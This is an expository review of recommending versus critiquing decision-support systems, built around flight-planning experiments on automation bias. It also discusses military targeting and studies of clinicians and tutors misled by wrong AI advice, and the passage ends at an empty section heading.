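# Recommending versus critiquing designs for decision-support systems

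## Two ways a computer can help with a decision

A decision-support system is a computer program that gives a person information for making a choice. Pilots, doctors and military staffs all use such systems, which range from simple displays of relevant facts to programs that deliver a finished answer. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, list three things these systems can do: describe a situation, forecast how it will develop, or recommend an action. Critiquing systems, or critics, don't fit neatly into any of these categories. With a critic, the person works out an answer first, and the program then looks for faults in it.

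An example from aviation shows the difference. An airliner is five minutes out of Portland, bound for Northbrook, near Chicago. A weather front has moved south across its route and produced a solid line of thunderstorms. Their tops reach 37,000 feet, but the aircraft can climb only to 33,000. A gap between two of the storm cells is forecast to close, so the aircraft will have to go around, either north or south. Each direction has many possible routes, which differ in fuel use, arrival time and turbulence. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave this problem to airline pilots using different versions of one planning program.

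In the most automated version, the program uses the flight plan and weather data to detect that the storms block the planned route. It immediately draws another route on the map, using default settings that keep the original destination and rule out any predicted turbulence or precipitation. The pilot, who has done nothing so far and may not have looked at the weather, then judges the new route and can accept it, keep the old one or devise a third. This is a recommending aid, a system that produces a solution, or a ranked list of solutions, before the person has settled on one.

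The least automated version reverses the order. The pilot studies the weather, chooses a direction and sketches a route by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that mark out the airways. The program then calculates the fuel remaining, the arrival time and the best altitudes for that route. This is close to a critic, but the pilot still has to notice whether anything is wrong with the route. For later systems, Layton and colleagues propose an alerting function that would tell the pilot when a route might run too close to a developing problem. That would make the program a critic, because it would point out a possible fault in the pilot's own route.

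*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) defines a critic as a program that takes in a problem and the person's own partial or complete solution, and produces a critique of that solution. An expert system, the older kind of advisory program, takes in only the problem and produces a solution. The critic most people know is the spelling checker, which can find the misspelt words in a letter without being able to write the letter.

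Irandoust, writing for Canada's defence research agency as groundwork for a program that critiques military plans, raised two objections to programs that deliver solutions. Such programs need a complete statement of the problem, which is unavailable in many real situations. They also leave users to accept or reject an answer that they had no part in making and may not fully understand. A critiquing program can work with less knowledge. A rule that warns whenever a route passes within a set distance of a storm cell needs no model of fuel consumption, and it works even if nobody can say which route is best.

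These arguments are based on design reasoning. The storm problem also shows a disadvantage of critiquing, which is that the pilot has to find a route alone before the system can critique it. Layton and colleagues expected pilots who sketched their own routes to have trouble finding ones that saved fuel and time because there were so many to search through. A critic that checks only for danger will accept a safe route even if it wastes a lot of fuel.

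### Brittleness and automation bias

Both designs tend to give poor output in situations their designers did not anticipate, a weakness called brittleness. The flight-planning program was brittle in one way: it treated forecasts as fact when it searched for routes. If the forecast showed a gap between two storms staying open, the program accepted a route through the gap and displayed it just like a good route, although any experienced pilot knows that storms stray from their forecast tracks.

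*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes the usual "safety valve" for this, which is to keep a person "in the loop" whose expertise can make up for what the program lacks. Three years earlier, the same researchers had called that principle too simplistic. People make errors too, and a program's design affects which data they look at and which alternatives they consider. A person formally in charge may still miss a bad suggestion that they are there to catch.

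Part of the reason is automation bias, accepting a computer's output without seeking or weighing evidence against it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it more loosely as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when the pilot flies the suggested route through the gap even though the current radar picture, a click away, shows the storms drawing together. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the aid did not flag it. For example, a pilot might overlook a new storm because no warning appeared.

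Recommending aids are the more obvious source of commission errors, since they supply the advice that people follow, but critics can cause both commission and omission errors. A mistaken critique can lead a pilot to abandon a sound route. A pilot may also take a lack of criticism to mean the route is fine, when it may only mean that nobody wrote a rule for the situation. A pilot who uses a critic has already looked at some weather and sketched a route to compare with the output, while a pilot who starts with a recommended route may have done neither. It seems reasonable to expect the first pilot to catch more of the machine's mistakes, but this prediction needs testing.

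Automation bias in the strict sense also does not cover everything that can go wrong. Some of the pilots Layton and colleagues observed accepted a poor route from the computer after working out an alternative, so they had not approved it blindly. The researchers concluded that labels such as overreliance are too shallow to guide a designer. A first proposal can influence the outcome even when the person looks for something better. For instance, the person may find a flaw in the only alternative and fall back on the proposal.

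### The levels-of-automation scale

Engineers have usually discussed decision aids as a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a scale of ten levels that later writers on automation took up widely. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. Advice comes in near the bottom:

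- At level 2, the computer offers a full set of options.
- At level 3, it narrows the set to a few.
- At level 4, it suggests one.

From level 5 up, the scale covers carrying out the decision. At level 5 the computer acts on its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

The storm problem fits these levels easily as long as the computer goes first. The program that draws a single new route on the map is at level 4. A level 3 program would display the best route north of the storm and the best route south of it. Layton and colleagues suggested that this design might be better because the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between the routes.

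A critic has no natural place on the scale. It cannot be at level 1, because it does help. At levels 2, 3 and 4 the computer offers options, but a critic that applies a safety rule to the pilot's route offers none. The higher levels concern execution, in which a critic plays no part. The scale ranks systems by how much of the decision the machine makes, regardless of who proposes first.

The scale has the same gap for programs that do generate solutions. Suppose a program works out its own best route but hides it until the pilot has committed to one, which is called a second-opinion design. The program suggests one option, so it belongs at level 4, along with a program that displays the same route before the pilot has looked at the radar. These two quite different ways of working get the same rating. Something similar happened in the flight-planning study, where one pilot decided from the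 radar picture to go north and only then asked the program for a route. Like other pilots who had not asked for a route, he received a single suggestion, but he already had his own choice to compare it with.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the scale into a method for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The model separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and lets each have its own level of automation. This helps somewhat, because a critic could be described as a good deal of automated analysis with no automated choice. But the same description fits a display that predicts where the storm will be in an hour, which the pilot sees before choosing a route. The model still leaves out the order in which the person and the computer make their proposals.

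### From intelligence to strike

In military targeting, the first proposal names a person, object or place to attack. The steps vary between armed forces, but *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the NATO version, which is fairly representative of Western practice. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, and a commander translates their guidance into military objectives. Analysts study how the adversary's forces and facilities depend on one another, and pick out candidates. Vetting then checks that the intelligence on each candidate is correct and that the target performs the function attributed to it. Validation checks whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The air, land, maritime or special-operations component then formally nominates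 the target for a joint list. Working groups review the target further, with legal advice, and a board presents it to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends it. Planners match weapons to the approved targets and estimate the collateral damage (the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects). The commander then gives final approval, and units plan and carry out the strike. In practice, the phases overlap and earlier ones are often repeated.

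Formal nomination therefore comes fairly late, after vetting and validation. In a wider sense, target nomination is the step at which a person or program proposes a target for attack, and this step begins with the analysts. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. A program that generates candidates would enter at this early stage, well before a commander sees any list, and everyone who checked a target afterwards would be checking a machine's proposal.

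Unlike decision-support systems, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, and Blanchard and Bruun place them only in the execution phase. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if people act on it. Human checks are therefore the main protection, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias could leave people passively approving the system's recommendations.

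Armed forces tend to answer this worry by saying that a human makes the final decision. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He added that AI tools could reduce work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets in under two weeks (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). Cooper did not identify the AI systems in use. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

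Cooper's assurance concerns who makes the final decision, and either design can satisfy it. A pilot still decides last whether he accepts the route on the screen or draws his own and revises it after a warning. Even so, it may matter whether the person or the computer makes the first proposal. Experiments that compare a recommending aid or a critic with no aid can show whether that design helps. To learn which helps more, researchers have to try both designs on the same task with comparable people, and they have seldom done so.

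## The flight-planning experiments

The study that supplied the Portland storm problem compared a computer that proposes routes with one that leaves the route to the pilot. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned 30 airline pilots to three versions of their planning program, ten to each. All three versions provided the same maps, weather and flight figures. In the sketching-only version, pilots drew their own routes. In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version included both tools and also displayed a route as soon as the case began.

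The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, gives a range of 1,200 to 28,000 hours. Training on the program took up about half of each three-hour session. The pilots then worked through four cases in the same order, talking aloud as they went. The researchers found no apparent link between a pilot's performance and his experience with aircraft or computers.

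Before the experiment, the researchers expected problems with both sketching and the automatic version. They thought pilots who received a route automatically would explore fewer alternatives and think less about whether the forecast might be wrong.

### Two cases with sound suggestions

In Case 1, the flight from Portland, all 30 pilots went north around the storms, which was the more direct way. Nine of the ten pilots in the on-request group and nine of the ten in the automatic group took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two sketchers chose that route, and six flew a wider path around it. If the versions made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 4 times in 1,000.

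The sketchers had also considered more routes. Four of them worked out routes both north and south of the storm, and none of the other 20 pilots did. Half of the automatic group never displayed the airways on the map, so they judged the computer's route without seeing which other legs it could have included.

Nobody made a serious mistake in Case 1. Layton and colleagues considered the computer's route and the wider ones all reasonable. Two pilots who sketched their routes left the original route later than they could have and so used slightly more fuel. The computer found the efficient turning point for the pilots who took its route.

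The researchers did not foresee that sketchers would fly wider around the storm. They had predicted in general terms that an automatic suggestion would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not notice that the prediction applied here. They later admitted that they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots in the automatic group.

In Case 2, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked the route from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. Detours to the north and south were nearly equal in length, but the northern one had a tailwind and the southern one a headwind. The southern detour was tempting because the storm cell there looked smaller. Four of the ten sketchers went south, on routes that used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Nine pilots in the on-request group and all ten in the automatic group went north, a difference that is barely statistically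 significant (p < 0.044).

Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map, so they did not know that the southern route faced a strong headwind. The pilots in the on-request group were even less thorough. Only three of the ten looked at the winds, yet nine ended up on the faster side. Because the computer suggested a sound route, they avoided the loss of time and fuel that those sketchers suffered by not checking the winds. This may have been partly luck, because the computer searched for the shortest route and the two ways round were so close in length.

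### A case with a poor suggestion

Layton and colleagues chose Case 3 because they knew the computer would handle it badly. The aircraft was two minutes out of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on its way to San Antonio, Texas. The storms were scattered over a wide area instead of forming one line, and some reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's ceiling. The pilot could go east or west, but both routes had problems.

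The computer's eastern route ran between two severe thunderstorms and extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged with the aircraft between them. The program did not account for this because it treated the forecast as certain. On the forecast map, the eastern route met the default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the program offered a western route, which the researchers considered much better. Pilots in the automatic group always saw the eastern route first, while those in the on-request group could get either route, depending on what they asked for.

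One pilot in the sketching group, three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose the poor eastern route. In their longer report, Smith and colleagues present as their main finding that the automatic design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan as the sketching design did.

The sketchers also had trouble in Case 3. Two of them made six attempts each before settling on a route. Another flew around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. While planning the first part of the flight, some pilots looked at the forecast map instead of the current one they needed, and seemed unaware which map was on the screen.

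The sketcher who chose the poor eastern route built it one fix at a time. At Pueblo, Colorado, he picked the next fix because it lay farther from a storm, and from there he chose the one after it. He never compared the eastern route with the western one. In the interview afterwards, he said the western route was clearly preferable. Layton and colleagues call his fix-by-fix strategy elimination by aspects, the psychologist Amos Tversky's term for discarding options on one criterion at a time without weighing them as wholes.

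Case 4 was simpler, with a single storm near Dallas on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Going south around it took three minutes longer than going north and used about 2 per cent more fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots generally try to pass upwind of thunderstorms. Seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group went north, as the computer suggested, compared with five in each of the other groups. That difference is too small to count as evidence of an effect. The researchers thought the design mattered less here because there were fewer routes to choose from. They also had no objective way to say which pilots were right, since some placed more value on staying clear of the storm.

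### How an early suggestion narrows evaluation

The researchers used the pilots' spoken comments to trace why the sketchers in Case 1 flew wider. At a fix labelled DPR on the map, north-west of the storm, a pilot could begin turning towards the destination or stay north for another leg. A sketcher had to choose between these legs to finish his route, so he enlarged that part of the map and saw that the shorter leg cut close to the forecast edge of the storm. This led him to ask what would happen if the storm moved farther than predicted, and he took the longer leg. One pilot who went wide talked about the storm moving north and checked how much farther north he could go.

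Pilots who received a finished route from the computer had no such choice to make. They usually looked at the route on a map of the whole country, where its distance from the storm seemed adequate. They might then check the turbulence, fuel and arrival time. One pilot in the on-request group asked for a route free of turbulence and precipitation. He saw that it was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and he accepted it. Nothing in his comments suggests that he considered whether the forecast might be wrong.

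This pilot checked the computer's work, but the program had already screened the route for turbulence and precipitation and had searched for a short one, so his checks were likely to confirm what it had done. Neither the program nor the pilot accounted for how far the forecast might be wrong. Pilots who sketched routes found it hard to avoid considering this, at least in Case 1, even though the instructions didn't tell them to.

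In case 3, pilots with a suggestion did not simply stop looking for alternatives. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out detailed routes in more than one direction.

| Case | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from Portland | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, from Oakland | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3, from Cheyenne | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4, from Albuquerque | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers. This may somewhat overstate the automatic group's exploration, because those pilots began with one route already on the screen and may have needed to add only one of their own to be counted. Still, most of them clearly did not accept the suggested route without examining it, but four of the ten chose it.

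Several of these pilots saw the computer's eastern route, then produced a western one, either by sketching it or by relaxing the limits. They rejected the western route because the display predicted moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. They had no third option in mind, so they returned to the eastern route. One pilot compared the eastern route's figures with those of the original flight plan before he looked at any weather. He later sketched a western route, dropped it because of the turbulence and accepted the eastern one. In the interview afterwards, he said he preferred the western route.

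Judging by turbulence alone favored the eastern route, because the program had selected it for having none in the forecast. The western route had a known and visible fault, while the danger on the eastern route was that the forecast might be wrong. The displays of current and forecast weather did not show how likely that was, so a pilot could compare the two routes carefully and still get the wrong answer.

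Layton and colleagues rejected the label "overreliance" because of these pilots. A reminder to consider alternatives would probably not have helped them, since they were already doing so. But the researchers concluded that pilots who saw the program's suggestion reasoned less about the uncertainty of the forecast, or not at all. One could still call that a kind of reliance, since the pilots adopted the program's assumption about the weather even when they questioned its route. That description is more useful to a designer than "overreliance" because it identifies what the pilots did not examine.

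The sketcher who went east made the same choice without any suggestion, which complicates the account. Planning one leg at a time had drawn pilots' attention to the edge of the storm in Case 1, but in Case 3 it drew his attention away from the larger choice between east and west. The effect of sketching depended on whether the important information was near the next leg or spread across the whole map.

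### How much the numbers can support

The Case 3 result is weaker than "four times as many" suggests, because it compares four pilots with one, in groups of ten. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the choice of route in this case. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30. If the automatic suggestion had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about three times in ten. Combining the two groups that could get routes from the computer gives 7 of 20 against 1 of 10, with a p-value of about 0.21.

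The evidence that suggestions change what pilots choose is much firmer. In Case 1, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer ended up with the one it proposed, compared with two of the ten sketchers. The Case 3 comments show how pilots came to accept a bad suggestion. The number of additional bad choices the suggestion caused remains uncertain.

The fixed order of the cases is another difficulty. Pilots in the automatic group received two sound suggestions before the poor one, which may have made them more willing to trust it. This is realistic, since a program in service would presumably be right most of the time. But pilots might have been more suspicious of a poor suggestion in the first case, and the study did not test this.

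The four cases also can't show which version would do best in regular use. Pilots using the sketching version lost time and fuel in Case 2, where the computer's advice was good, while more of those using the automatic version accepted a dangerous route in Case 3, where the advice was poor. An airline would need to know how often each kind of situation occurs. The four cases can't be used to estimate the program's normal failure rate, because the researchers picked Case 3 knowing that the program failed on it. They also stressed that every plan the pilots chose in Cases 1, 2 and 4 was acceptable, whichever version they used.

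The sketching-only version left the pilot to notice almost any fault in his route, so the study also should not be read as a trial of critiquing. According to Smith and colleagues, the basic program had a window for important notices, such as a warning that the aircraft would run out of fuel before reaching its destination. That warning was a critic with a single rule, but all three versions were built on the same basic program, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

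Depending on its rules, a more complete critic might have stopped the sketcher who went between the storms, or alerted the pilot who flew around them that his route used 24 per cent more fuel than necessary. But a critic that checked routes only for forecast turbulence and precipitation would not have flagged the eastern route, because the program had used those same checks to choose it.

### The same experiment with dispatchers

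Airline dispatchers also plan flights, preparing and revising routes from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) described an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. The researchers wanted to know when the computer's suggestions improved or worsened dispatchers' planning, and how the suggestions changed their thinking.

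In 1997 Smith and colleagues analyzed the 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together. They concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision. Because people assess the situation before they compare routes, someone whose picture of the weather has formed around one proposed route may judge every later route against that picture.

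The second experiment nearly doubled the number of participants and extended the work to people whose regular job is planning routes, which makes it less likely that the effect was limited to pilots. But the experiments were otherwise identical, so any odd feature of the Cheyenne problem could have affected both results.

The 1997 paper also lists several reasons a program can be brittle. Its designers may fail to anticipate a situation, or they may consider it but wrongly predict how the program will behave. They may make an error in building the program, or simplify the task on purpose to save money or time or because the technology cannot do better. Treating forecasts as fact looks like a deliberate simplification. The flight planner's designers understood this weakness well enough to build Case 3 around it, but the designers of a program in service may not know its weaknesses.

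### Proposed remedies

Layton and colleagues looked for ways to keep the computer's help with searching while making pilots examine the important data. They did not recommend removing the computer's suggestions, because without them pilots often found routes that used much more fuel and time and were no better in other respects. In an emergency, a long search could also take time and attention the pilot needed for other things.

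They proposed displaying the best route on each side of a storm, but warned that pilots could fixate on those routes and overlook a better one that the computer had missed, or fail to see that one of the displayed routes was poor. Case 3 gives some support for the warning, since several pilots in the automatic group had both an eastern and a western route displayed and still chose badly.

Another proposal was to hide or dim every airway with more than light turbulence, which would narrow pilots' search for a route without recommending one. Such a filter would need care, since several pilots went wrong in Case 3 by rejecting a route because of turbulence alone.

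In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (2022), Friesen, Borst and colleagues later tested a related idea with eight helicopter pilots, using a display that showed the range of possible paths. In situations that the designers had not planned for, pilots chose the best path 14 times out of 16 with this display, compared with 6 times when the display suggested a single path. They also chose the best path 14 times with a basic map, so the extra information neither improved nor worsened their choices in those situations. The pilots still preferred the display that suggested a path.

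Layton and colleagues wanted the weather displays to make it obvious whether a map showed current or forecast conditions. They also suggested combining related information, such as precipitation and turbulence at different altitudes, though they noted this would be hard to design. Adding more data was unlikely to help by itself, because some pilots had ignored the wind map and a number did not know how to read wind strength or direction from it. Animation might help pilots see how the weather would change over a whole flight. The researchers also suggested a second human check, with the crew reviewing a dispatcher's proposed routes, or the other way round.

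Based on Case 4, the researchers recommended keeping the sketching tool in every version. Experienced pilots disagreed about whether a wider margin from the storm was worth a few extra minutes and some fuel, and a program with one fixed set of priorities could not satisfy them all. Pilots therefore needed a way to build and compare their own routes, even when the computer offered several.

The alerting function was the remedy closest to critiquing. The program could apply a similar check to its own routes and withhold any that came too near a developing problem. This would have kept the eastern route in Case 3 off the screen, if the check allowed for errors in the forecast. The warning about fixation also applied here, because a pilot might assume that the remaining routes were safe or that no others were worth considering.

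Flyways, a commercial program, now advises dispatchers while they plan a route. It can point out a possible improvement, such as a slight change of course that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. The sketchers who flew into a headwind in Case 2 lacked this kind of help. Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial of Flyways in 2020, and Aerospace America reported that dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of its suggestions during the trial. They were evidently willing to reject its advice, but the acceptance rate does not show whether they rejected the right suggestions.

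Layton and colleagues thought the hardest part of the design was protecting against the pilot's own errors, because the designers would first have to predict them. They had failed to predict how pilots would behave in Case 1, even though they had designed both the program and the problem. They advised other designers to work through many specific situations in detail, predicting what a user would look at and do at each step, and then to test the program with real users. Members of the same research group built a full critic for blood-bank technologists, whose errors are easier to list in advance.

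## Wrong recommendations in other tasks

The Cheyenne case suggested that showing pilots a poor route on the screen leads them to choose badly, but the evidence was only four pilots against one. Several other experiments have given people wrong computer advice and counted their errors. The most useful ones also had people do the task without advice, since some would have made errors anyway.

### Cockpit experiments

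*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

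There were 100 events over eight short flights. The aid missed six of them, and students who had it missed those six 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time. That figure has no control, because students without the aid received no wrong instructions.

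Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84. They got about 11 more right than the unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer right on the 12 where it failed. The unaided students had almost no trouble with those 12 events, while the students with the aid got more than half of them wrong. Anyone who looked only at the totals would see a modest improvement and miss the harm the aid did on those 12 events.

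The students underrated the aid on average. They thought it detected 81 per cent of events, when it actually detected 94 per cent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) recounts trials in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false engine-fire message. Nearly all shut the engine down, although they had five other indicators to check. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

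The 41 per cent figure is relevant to critics too, although Skitka's aid was not one, because a critic's users may also take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

In the monitoring task, the aid's good advice outweighed the bad. It probably did not in a study of icing, where the aid was wrong more often. Ice on an aircraft's wings requires a different response from ice on its tail, and pilots cannot always see which has iced up. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

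Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the display was right, and worse when it was wrong. Errors did the most harm with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. In a report on the wider project, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) gave stall rates of 30 per cent without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information, but did not say which display these figures describe. At 70 per cent reliability, the aided stall rate would average about 39 per cent, so pilots would have stalled less often without the aid.

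A status display gives the pilot a diagnosis before he has reached his own, so it is not a critic. But the result suggests that an aid does less harm when it leaves the choice of action to the person. Sarter and Schroeder thought status displays might be better unless designers could assume perfect reliability. Bragg and colleagues made an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where a pilot has to act at once and a command may be worth the risk of some wrong actions.

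Pritchett (2001), in *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures*, had 12 airline pilots test an aid for planning emergency landings. Each pilot had 15 minutes to plan an approach and then flew it. The pilots sometimes had only paper charts, and sometimes also had either a basic planner, which predicted the flight path from the actions they entered, or a version of it that started with a ready-made plan.

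In the last scenario, a damaged aileron made it hard to turn left, but the planner's model of the aircraft had the damage reversed. Three of the four pilots who followed the planner overshot the radio beam that leads to the runway, compared with two of the eight who didn't follow it. Pritchett considered these numbers too small for statistics. The pilots also chose whether to follow the planner, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

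The results of the six earlier scenarios, in which the planner worked properly, counted against critiquing. The basic planner was close to a critic, since it took the pilot's own plan and marked in red any stretch that broke the aircraft's limits. Pilots took longest to land with it, reported the highest workload while planning, and liked it least. Pritchett concluded that an aid for this job has to suggest safe paths as well as check them. However, pilots had to enter each action on a keypad they found cumbersome, and she accepted that this may have made the results worse. Pilots did not land significantly faster with the ready-made plans than with paper charts.

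The same report includes a study of 12 Army helicopter pilots. In their final scenario, one engine was failing and a new warning display wrongly directed them to shut down the good one. Four pilots followed the display and crashed. Five ignored it and flew on safely, two began to follow it and then corrected themselves, and one reduced power on the good engine and landed without identifying the problem. No pilot flew this scenario without the display, but all 12 had dealt correctly with a similar failure earlier in the session.

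### Clinicians and tutors using recent AI

These aviation studies are more than 20 years old, and their aids were crude by present standards. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 American clinicians, nearly all in hospital medicine. The clinicians used records of real cases to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination, and each condition had its own standard treatment.

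The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model that scored the likelihood of each condition. The researchers chose three of those six because the model was misleading about at least one condition. On the misleading predictions, treatment accuracy fell to 50 per cent, from 62 per cent when clinicians worked alone. Random guessing would also have scored 50 per cent, because each decision was whether or not to give a treatment. Physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, showed the same trend, but it was larger among the latter.

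The clinicians had read the case notes and seen the chest X-ray before the predictions appeared, so they could form their own view first, but they did not have to record it. Seeing the evidence first was not enough to stop wrong predictions from misleading them.

For about half of the clinicians, the model withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to their judgment. Their accuracy was 55 per cent, better than with the wrong predictions but below the 62 per cent without AI. They also left more patients without a treatment they needed. Perhaps some took the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for part of the drop from 62 per cent. Tiredness can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, because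 the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a verdict on each item, and the researchers made it wrong on 4 of every 20 items. Without AI, the tutors misjudged 52 per cent of the kind of item the AI got wrong, so these were hard for people too. When they saw the AI's verdict, they misjudged 66 per cent. Among lay people, the error rate rose from 54 to 76 per cent.

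The table gives error rates when the aid was wrong or silent. The tasks and errors differ too much to compare the rows.

| Participants and task | Source | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, missed events | Skitka | 3% | 41% |
| Pilots, stalls in icing | Bragg and colleagues | 30% | 89% |
| Clinicians, wrong treatment decisions | Jabbour and colleagues | 38% | 50% |
| Tutors, misjudged praise | Chen and colleagues | 52% | 66% |
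| Lay people, misjudged praise | Chen and colleagues | 54% | 76% |

The harm again did not show in the tutors' average. Their accuracy over all 20 items rose only from 69.6 to 70.3 per cent when they saw the AI's verdict, because the verdict helped them on the easier items about as much as it hurt them on the others.

In this experiment, wrong verdicts misled fewer tutors than lay people, but this is weak evidence that expertise protects people. The tutors were no better than the lay people at the task without AI, so their training may have increased their confidence more than their skill. They also rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts, so lay people with AI were more accurate overall. The clinicians and helicopter pilots are a better guide to what happens when professionals get wrong advice in their own work, and many of them followed it.

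### Explanations and other remedies

Chen and colleagues also tested whether explanations would help people spot the system's mistakes. When GPT-4 added a written explanation, tutors' error rate on the items it got wrong rose further, from 66 to 75 per cent, and lay people's rose from 76 to 80 per cent. The written explanations also made people less likely to reject correct verdicts, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. The time spent on each item rose from 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 12. Highlighting the relevant words had no significant effect on reliance.

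This is to be expected when the same model produces both the verdict and the explanation. If the model has misread the case, its reasons will usually support the misreading, and a person needs some independent knowledge to see the mistake. The pilots' turbulence checks in the Cheyenne case had a similar weakness. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a further difficulty, which is that language models produce invented facts as fluently and confidently as real ones. People who are short of time or attention may then accept an answer without checking it.

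Results from medicine are similar. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, cites an earlier trial by Jabbour's group in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

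Telling people to check does not seem to work much better. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions, told some students that they must verify every instruction, and gave some a partner to help watch the instruments. None of these measures reduced errors. Students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.6 on average compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

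One remedy that has worked is showing users how confident the system is. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* describes a later icing experiment with 30 instructor pilots. Half of them knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the others saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and was more likely to reverse an initial response that was not working. Unlike a written justification, a low confidence reading can warn the pilot that the advice may be bad. A confidence measure would not have helped with the Cheyenne route if the program had based it on a forecast that it treated as certain.

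Showing people the evidence behind an answer may help for a similar reason. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. Participants opened the sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, so the names of the sources may have mattered more than their contents. In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues gave 208 non-experts an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, along with the documents it had used. Participants overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But the experiment had no comparison group working without the AI, and rating the documents as useful does not show that they prevented errors.

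*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted correct AI advice and rejected incorrect advice. Explanations and other interventions improved these decisions in seven studies, worsened them in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results offer little guidance about professionals.

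### When ignoring good advice costs more

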